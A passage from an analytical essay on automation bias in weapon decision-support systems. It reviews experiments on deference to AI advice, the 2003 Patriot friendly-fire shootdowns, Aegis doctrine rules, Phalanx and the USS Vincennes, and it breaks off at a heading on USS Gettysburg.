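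Students decided faster with the ranking, but their accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.222). Those with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than those with a correct one (p = 0.024). Cummings and Guerlain thought this suggested automation bias, though they said it did not establish cause and effect. The problem that included extra intelligence may also have been harder. A better test would have compared students given the wrong ranking with others who had the same extra intelligence but no ranking.

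Still, the result was enough for Cummings and Guerlain to leave the ranking out of their next prototype. The computer would find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, and the controller would choose among them. Cummings and Guerlain also cited an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate computer advice did better than unaided pilots, but those with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should display the situation and not tell the pilot what to do.

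### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they saw ten partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds each. They gave an answer, usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

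Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Their reliance on the AI rose and then fell with their general background in AI. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it.

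That may be right, but only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data for the top of the curve. "Background" also meant things like programming, using apps and reading the news. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an operator who has used one weapon system for years.

Switching was also not necessarily a mistake. About half of the advice was correct, and participants had little reason to prefer their own answers, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given 2.5.

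Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

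Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the gap in automation bias between the cadets and the public, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against the public's 52 percent, but the gap in automation bias remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The cadets also switched more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when they described it as still in training (4.6 percent), while the public treated the two almost alike.

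The cadets had an 8.3 percent chance of being misled, but they presumably missed some of the other 91.7 percent of errors too. In those cases, the cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and so could not correct it.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make under-reliance far more common than over-reliance. This is probably an overestimate, because it counts everyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice, and it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers nearly all of them (516).

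### Simulated drone strikes and a moral dilemma

People deferred much more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

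When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, only slightly better than chance. They retained some judgment, since reversing 58.3 percent of answers at random would have lowered their accuracy to about 46 percent. Participants also reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed in a second experiment.

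This result probably differs from the West Point one largely because the cadets could compare the picture with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a memory of something they had seen for less than a second. (The two rates are not directly comparable, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed.) Following the robot was also not obviously foolish, since nobody had told the participants that it was guessing, and they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. The experiment shows that people will defer to a machine with no track record, even about killing, but it does not show that they will ignore clear signs that the machine is unreliable.

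Advice can also change people's views about whose lives matter most, so it might affect the scores a commander gives to a program like the one Zurek and colleagues designed. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the civilians would cause the fewest deaths, about 4 million, while sacrificing all the soldiers would cause about 6 million.

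When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen ended with their original answers. Robot and human advisers had about the same influence.

There was no right answer, so the study does not measure how well people catch errors. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that a commander's approval is an independent check when a program suggests how to weigh civilian deaths.

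### Whether explanations help

A rule-based program can show which rules led to its recommendation. None of the experiments above compared participants who were given such reasons with participants who weren't, so they don't show whether the reasons help people catch wrong recommendations. In some civilian experiments, mostly with learned systems, explanations helped people detect wrong outputs. Many others found no effect, and in some, people with explanations accepted more wrong advice.

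Part of the reason may be effort. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), explanations could reduce over-reliance if engaging with them took less effort or benefited people more. An officer with two minutes to approve a strike has little reason to read an explanation that takes ten minutes to check. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs get users to verify the advice themselves, and that overly simple or overly demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

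An explanation can make people more confident without helping them. In Holbrook's first experiment, the robot agreed with participants at random, yet those who kept their answer after it agreed became 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

A list of the rules that fired would probably be most useful when the program has a false fact. If TATR's explanation included poor weather and the officer could see a clear sky, he would know what to correct. The list would be less useful when the program has left something out. The students with the wrong missile ranking would have seen the correct flight times, priorities and time each missile could circle, but they would have had to notice for themselves that the intelligence report was missing. A designer could add a list of what the program had not considered, but it would include only omissions that somebody had thought of.

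Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the program's. In some civilian experiments, this improved decisions or made people less likely to go along with the AI. The aircraft and drone experiments already worked this way, and Holbrook's participants still gave in most of the time. TATR lacked this protection because it showed officers its ranked list of targets first.

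### Conditions that favour each kind of error

Over-reliance is more likely when people doubt their own judgment. Holbrook's participants who gave in to the robot had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who did not. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent also deferred to it more. A good record can increase over-reliance, because people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

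Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, tested whether missile-strike planners rely more on automation when they are short of time. The planners used it more often, but the way they solved the problems did not change significantly. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* notes that cockpit interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained airline pilots, so training does not remove the risk.

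People are more likely to under-rely on an automated system when they are confident in their own ability, distrust AI in general, or have seen the system fail. Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that a failure makes people trust a system less, even if it is normally very reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS *Vincennes* as an example of people rejecting correct automated information.

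*I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, by O'Donovan, Raglin and colleagues, raises the possibility that people who most need advice are the least willing to take it, because they overrate their own skill. But Horowitz and Kahn found that participants who got every practice round wrong followed the AI more often than those with perfect scores, perhaps because the practice had shown them how badly they were doing. Operators might benefit from similar feedback, though in war they often cannot get it.

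### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

The experiments may differ most from real operations in how often the advice is wrong. In the aircraft and drone experiments, it was wrong about half the time. An operator who reviews 20 recommendations a day from a program that makes one mistake in 1,000 will see a mistake about once every 50 days. The experiments do not show whether he would still be checking carefully after approving a thousand good recommendations. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for anyone to become tired or bored the way a crew does after weeks without a real attack.

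Nobody in these experiments was in danger. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children, and participants said they took the task seriously, but they knew no child would die. *The Development of Overtrust*, a study in which misplaced trust in a robot could kill a fictional cat, acknowledges that people might choose differently if their own pet were at risk. Fear could make an operator check more carefully or accept the first answer offered. In Navy simulations, short deadlines and ambiguous information made officers more likely to fixate on one task and look for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs.

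Kahn and colleagues point out that the organisation is at fault if its procedures require operators to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants. CNAS (2017) says that experience with highly automated air defences, such as the Patriot system, which its crews trusted too much, has not all been positive. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when recommendations come quickly, a person may end up passively approving them, which would make a decision-support system an autonomous weapon in practice.

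Even an alert officer with plenty of time can catch only the errors that his information reveals. Suppose a program makes 50 wrong recommendations, 30 because of false sensor data and 20 because of bad rules. An officer who sees only the same sensor data may catch all 20 errors caused by bad rules, but he has little chance of catching the other 30. He would need a separate source of information for those, such as a second sensor or a soldier who can see the target.

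## The Patriot shootings of friendly aircraft in 2003

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, the Patriot crews believed that they or the troops around them were under attack. Investigators later identified what the missiles had hit, so there is no doubt the crews were wrong.

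Patriot classifies targets using rules coded into its software. It is not a textbook expert system, which has a rule base that specialists can read and a separate inference engine. The shootings are still relevant evidence because people wrote the rules in advance from what they knew about missiles, a computer applied them to the radar data, and the resulting label largely determined whether a battery fired.

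### From a radar track to a missile symbol

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station with two operators at screens. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the battery sorts targets into six identities, such as "assumed friend", "unknown" and "hostile".

By 2003 the software also had to recognise ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc and fall at great speed, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, explains that Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including a failure to answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. This signal is a coded question that friendly aircraft answer automatically.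 Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted version called Mode 1, and there was also an encrypted version called Mode 4.

In simplified form, the rule for anti-radiation missiles was:

IF the flight profile fits an anti-radiation missile AND no identification reply arrives, THEN label the track an anti-radiation missile.

A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of a missile, because a friendly aircraft's equipment may be broken.

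Operators choose between two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer detects and processes targets, but a person has to order each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer selects targets and fires at them unless an operator overrides it. A separate setting determines whether the computer or the operators identify targets, so a person may decide to fire while relying entirely on the computer's identification.

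*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar weapons for more than 35 years. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, which is much emptier than the airspace Patriot shares with aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to work through every step of an engagement.

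### The Tornado

A Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so either date is correct. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base. It had just begun its descent and was at a little under 18,000 feet.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification signal and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

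The British board of inquiry found the criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. It thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. As far as the published findings show, the software met its specification, so verification would have found nothing wrong with it. Validation for this war might have revealed the problem, because it would have included friendly aircraft descending towards a base near the battery.

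The crew, like the computer, followed written rules when they attacked the allied aircraft. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The board concluded that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had mislabelled.

Few other safeguards remained. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's did not reply, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's equipment before engine start and found it working.

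Accounts differ on whether a person or the computer fired. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides, notes a belief that both shootings happened in automatic mode. The slides date from the day before US Central Command announced its findings on the Tornado. The British board's conclusion that the crew launched the missile is better evidence, because the board had witness statements from American personnel. That conclusion suggests a human decided to fire, although the board did not say which mode the system was in.

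Sources also disagree about how much time the crew had. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its operators, gives less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry gives a minute. Hawley may have been counting from a later moment. The British figure is safer because it comes directly from the inquiry. A minute might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery, though not for much discussion.

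### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. Hawley explains that they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the computer could select a target but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over Iraq. UPI (2003) reported that in his last email home he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*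 (2004), Central Command found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

According to the Post, the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's more specific account, an officer at the centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Riggs (2004) describes the same sequence in *Blue On Blue*, a CBS 11 television report that relied partly on unnamed sources. The two versions are compatible if Central Command described the order by its effect. The computer therefore most likely launched the missiles automatically, after an order that nobody meant as an order to fire.

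The standby precaution had turned a routine command into a trigger, a weakness it shared with the single override signal in Arkin's governor.

It is less clear what the computer was tracking. In 2007 Hawley wrote that it had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that radar interference had caused a false track, and that the Patriot missile, which has its own seeker, searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. Stricter criteria could stop the computer from mistaking an aircraft for a missile, but might not help with a false track that behaves exactly like one. Investigators had little evidence to settle the question because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

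Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted, though Hawley reports that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer at the centre for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging the officer with hindsight. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had also violated standard launch procedures, but that the official summary gave no details.

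A second shooting nearly followed. Riggs's sources told him that the crew of another battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the label on the plane of White's fellow pilot change from unknown aircraft to ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but its officers had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next day, the crew of the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles on their screen at once. They had authority to fire but didn't because they no longer trusted the system.

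### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

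Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. US units hit friendly aircraft in two false engagements, which is about one per 20,500 sorties but 18 percent of the 11 engagements they carried out.

This share depends on how many enemy missiles there are as well as on how well the weapon classifies tracks. The first row below shows what happened in Iraq, and the others change one number at a time:

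| Chance of a false engagement per sortie | Enemy missiles engaged | Expected false engagements in 41,000 sorties | Share of engagements that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,500 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 205,000 | 9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 900 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The third row resembles the kind of war that Patriot's automatic procedures suited. With 900 missiles arriving, a crew that stopped to question each one could let many through, and two lost aircraft might be an acceptable loss. In the quiet month in the last row, every engagement would be a mistake. An army could therefore test a weapon thoroughly for a heavy missile attack and still be wrong to trust it in a sky full of its own aircraft.

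Sorties are a rough measure of exposure. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were only one million, two false engagements would be one in 500,000, and the manufacturer could truthfully say that Patriot had avoided firing in more than 99.999 percent of them. (With only two events, the true rate could be a good deal higher or lower.)

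Mislabelled tracks were much more common than false engagements. Riggs wrote that there had been hundreds of false missile tracks. Before the invasion, he was in a command post in Kuwait when a contractor threw open the door and yelled "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. People caught most of these errors, but supervision that usually works can still fail when there are enough false tracks.

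There is a serious argument for firing anyway. Bertuccelli points out that a missile that gets through could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If we assume 1,000 deaths and 10 deaths, a crew trying to minimise expected deaths should fire whenever the chance of a real missile exceeds about 1 percent (10 ÷ 1,010). By this arithmetic, even a crew that knew it had an 18 percent chance of hitting an ally should fire.

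The case for shooting first is much stronger against a ballistic missile carrying a chemical warhead toward a crowded camp than against the anti-radiation missile the crew thought it faced in the Tornado case. An anti-radiation missile would probably have hit the radar, which has nobody inside while it operates, according to the U.S. Army manual. The crew nearby would still have been in danger, and losing the radar would have left the battery unable to protect the troops around it. However, the crew had been trained to engage early even against this lesser threat.

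### Undisciplined automation

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's team to find out how his branch had got into this position. He worried about his operators' lack of vigilance and what he called their "absolute trust in automation". The team interviewed staff, watched training and read the inquiries' reports, some of which were classified.

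Hawley traced the shootings to "undisciplined automation", a term from human factors research. It means that designers automate whatever they can and users adopt the result, without either group considering the effect on the people who have to supervise it. Patriot's operators had to handle whatever the computer could not, but according to Hawley, the system's developers paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them.

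The most damaging part of his account is that the Army already knew from a series of operational tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the Army did not cover it in operators' training or procedures. Operators were expected to make up for the computer's known errors, but no test checked whether they could. Many crews did not know about these errors and went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

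According to an internal Army document that Riggs quotes, a Patriot battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks just before the war, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

Training made matters worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the most important positions. Hawley thinks automation bias was the predictable result and puts little of the blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them to do.

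Hawley had a stake in this argument, since he had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He also gives no figures for how often the tests revealed misclassification, so an outsider cannot judge how strong the warning was. But the Defense Science Board independently found that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix the problem. The crews who held fire after White's death also support Hawley's case, because they show that some operators checked the computer once they knew it could be wrong.

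### Rules, equipment, communications and training

For the Tornado, the Ministry of Defence's findings allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed. The table lists what could have been different and what would probably have followed:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The Tornado answers in Mode 4 | no missile label and no engagement |
| The criteria fit only Iraq's known missiles | the descent is much less likely to match |
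| The crew wait longer | the label probably changes as the flight path changes |
| The battery has its own link to headquarters | the crew are more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| The battery has the Mode 1 codes | possibly a reply, unless the power failure silenced both modes |
| Planners take account of where Patriot can fire | the Tornado might take a different route |

The Patriot system labelled the Tornado a missile because its descent matched a missile's and it did not answer identification signals. Both conditions were required, so the error cannot be neatly apportioned between them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers such signals, and found no negligence by the Patriot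 crew.

The broad criteria for classifying a target as a missile probably deserve the largest share of the blame. Mode 4 had performed so badly in exercises that some friendly aircraft could be expected not to answer. A rule that counts silence as evidence of a missile must therefore require either a much closer match with a known missile or a second kind of evidence. The transponder fault affected one aircraft, whereas the broad criteria endangered any silent aircraft whose descent near a battery resembled a missile's.

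Communications problems were almost as important a cause. In his MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), Scott McCarthy points out that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4. Because its communications equipment was missing, the battery lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and this probably also contributed to the missing Mode 1 codes. Several safeguards that seemed independent therefore depended partly on the same shipment of equipment.

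Better connections between units are not always enough to prevent a mistaken shooting. In the F/A-18 case, two batteries and a command centre were in contact, and each made the others more certain of the same mistake. If interference between radars produced the false track, its appearance on several screens did not independently confirm that it was real. A pilot in the area or an airborne radar of a different type would have been a more useful check than another Patriot battery.

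More time or better training might also have saved White. According to Riggs, an operator could press a tab to see whether a target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check. Checking might have exposed the error, but the crew had seconds to react and did not know that an order to get ready would fire the weapon.

### Remedies and later tests

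The first remedy, keeping launchers on standby, helped to cause the second shooting. After White's death, the Air Force imposed a much stricter rule, allowing Patriot batteries to engage only with its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that ballistic missiles would often arrive too quickly for this to work. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, and fortunately there were no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. In 2017 the Air Force still controlled permission to fire.

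The British inquiry led to recommendations that controllers check every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off, and that engineers make the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every type of failure. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode 4, sharing more information between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors do not rely on a reply from the aircraft, but the enemy could try to use them too.

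The Army then developed new Patriot software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to deal with many of the problems from Iraq. It also tried out a larger command post that would take over the decision to fire from the two people in the battery's control station. Hawley's team watched a test of both, after training that lasted until the summer of 2006. Hawley wrote that false engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".

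The unit had not learned to use the new software properly, and Hawley himself thought that poor preparation undermined the validity of the test, so the results do not prove that the software was bad. But Army evaluators concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for, which is a fault in the complete system whether one blames the software or the training. The formal request to release the software mostly omitted these problems.

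By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added incidents like those in Iraq to its training, and taught operators how to question the computer's labels. Hawley considered this real progress, but training was not much longer than before, and crews still moved on before mastering the job. Similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley published no error rates, so it is impossible to say how much safer Patriot had become.

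The US Navy has since had a similar accident with a different weapon. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired missiles at friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing another, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Nobody died. The Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025 (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of mistakes after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The findings do not show whether Patriot's rules have improved, but they suggest that the training and equipment problems of 2003 were not limited to Patriot or the Army, and that knowing about them for two decades was not enough to prevent another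 shooting.

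## Automatic engagement rules on warships

The Aegis combat system, which combines a warship's radars, computers and missiles, lets the crew write some of the rules themselves and change them when the threat changes. Patriot crews in 2003, by contrast, had to use missile criteria that engineers had written into the software for use anywhere in the world. The Navy first deployed Aegis in 1983, on the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga*, and most large American surface warships now carry it.

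### Doctrine statements

A doctrine statement is a stored if-then rule about tracks. Its conditions can include a track's distance, speed, height, heading and answer to an identification signal. Its result is either an identification, such as "hostile", or an engagement. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, refers to people entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions". One statement's result can also be another's condition. If one statement wrongly labels a track hostile and a second fires at hostile tracks, the second will launch a missile at that track.

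How much Aegis does by itself depends on its settings. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), describes four modes. In manual mode, people carry out most of the steps. Two intermediate modes automate more of the preparation, but a person still has to fire. In the fourth, Auto-Special, Aegis fires at any track that meets the conditions of an active statement unless somebody stops it. Ships without Aegis can have a similar choice. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, describes a self-defence system that either displays a recommendation to engage or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself.

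Rich Calabrese, a director at Aegis's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* that the system could in theory run fully autonomously, and that crews choose how far to trust it. He expected them to rely increasingly on "command by negation", in which the system acts unless a person vetoes it. Calabrese has a product to sell, but he is right that crews have little time to respond. A cruise missile flying at 520 knots covers 12 nautical miles in 83 seconds.

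The captain is responsible for using these modes. A Navy training slide published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes a weapon posture in which automatic engagement is allowed "at command discretion". Its notes add that operators must take further steps before the ship can fire. A specialist enters the rules. *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of an AEGIS Cruiser Combat Information Center* (Calfee, 2003) models an air-defence team of 11 people, one of whom, the combat systems coordinator, has the skill of using Aegis doctrine.

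The crew can stop automatic fire by deactivating a statement, vetoing a single engagement, or turning a key that blocks every launch. Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense until 2017, points out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that Aegis can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

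### An invented statement and two tracks

The Navy keeps the values in its real statements secret. The following one is invented, using the kinds of evidence that public sources describe:

IF the track is within 15 nautical miles AND its speed is at least 400 knots AND it is below 1,000 feet AND its course is within 10 degrees of the ship AND it gives no valid friendly reply, THEN identify it as a hostile missile and engage.

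Suppose that a cruise missile approaches the ship, and so does a friendly jet with a broken transponder, on its way back to an aircraft carrier nearby:

| Condition | Cruise missile | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15 nautical miles | 12 (met) | 12 (met) |
| At least 400 knots | 520 (met) | 300 (not met) |
| Below 1,000 feet | 50 (met) | 2,000 (not met) |
| Course within 10 degrees of the ship | 2 (met) | 4 (met) |
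| No valid friendly reply | none (met) | none (met) |
| Result | engage | no engagement |

The statement gives the right answer both times. The jet fails to prove that it is friendly, so its safety depends on its speed and height.

Now suppose the enemy starts sending attack drones, which fly at about 100 knots. An officer adds a second speed band to the statement, from 80 to 200 knots, to cover them. The jet still seems safe, because its speed of 300 knots falls between the two bands. But a jet landing on a carrier slows to about 140 knots and descends below 1,000 feet. It will then meet every condition unless it turns well away from the cruiser. The officer's change was a sensible response to a real threat, and someone testing it on jets in normal flight would find nothing wrong.

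### The Phalanx gun

Many warships also carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires at missiles in the last mile or so before they hit. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis and Patriot among systems that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Phalanx's criteria are much simpler than a set of doctrine statements. Its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum that operators can adjust, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. The gun does not use identification signals, so a friendly aircraft that flies towards the ship at the right speed can qualify as a target. The aircraft's main protection is that the crew has not switched the gun to automatic.

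In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* fired its Phalanx gun at a target towed by a US Navy A-6 Intruder. The gun hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. The radar may have locked onto the aircraft from the start, or switched to it from the target. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

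A better speed limit would not have prevented this, because an aircraft and the target it tows move at the same speed in nearly the same direction. The exercise was safe only if a person waited long enough, and he acted too soon.

### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, and his team could compare the crew's testimony with the data Aegis had recorded.

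The recordings showed an aircraft in a civilian air corridor, climbing steadily at an ordinary speed and answering with a civilian identification code. Fogarty's team concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. But the design made the information hard to use. The large screens in the control room left out altitude, so the crew had to read it from small displays and compare successive numbers to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

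Several of the crew thought that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. They believed it was an F-14 largely because a sailor reported a military identification code. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, where it picked up a genuine reply from another aircraft. Fogarty's report gave stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data as likely reasons for the crew's other mistakes.

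The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire after the aircraft had failed to answer repeated radio warnings. The missiles were not launched automatically under a doctrine statement.

The case is therefore weak evidence against automatic rules. A person fired because he believed something that the system's own data contradicted, and the investigation suggested that he might have held fire if he had relied on that data alone. The invented statement above would not have triggered an attack, because the airliner was at about 12,000 feet. But a statement meant to stop attacking fighters could have had no altitude limit and covered any aircraft that was close, approaching at more than 350 knots and silent on the military identification mode. Flight 655 would probably have met those conditions, so the case also does not show that automatic rules would have saved it.

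Work thinks the shooting happened because the ship's commanders were overloaded, and that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. That is plausible, and the Navy's later research on threat ratings had a similar aim. He also notes that, in one analysis of the war in Afghanistan, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and that people made most of those errors. Since people also did most of the identifying, their share of the errors does not show that machines would make fewer.

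The *Vincennes* incident is more useful as evidence about human supervision. If the ship had been in automatic mode, the same people who believed that a climbing airliner was diving at them would have been responsible for vetoing a bad engagement.

### USS *Gettysburg*, 2024

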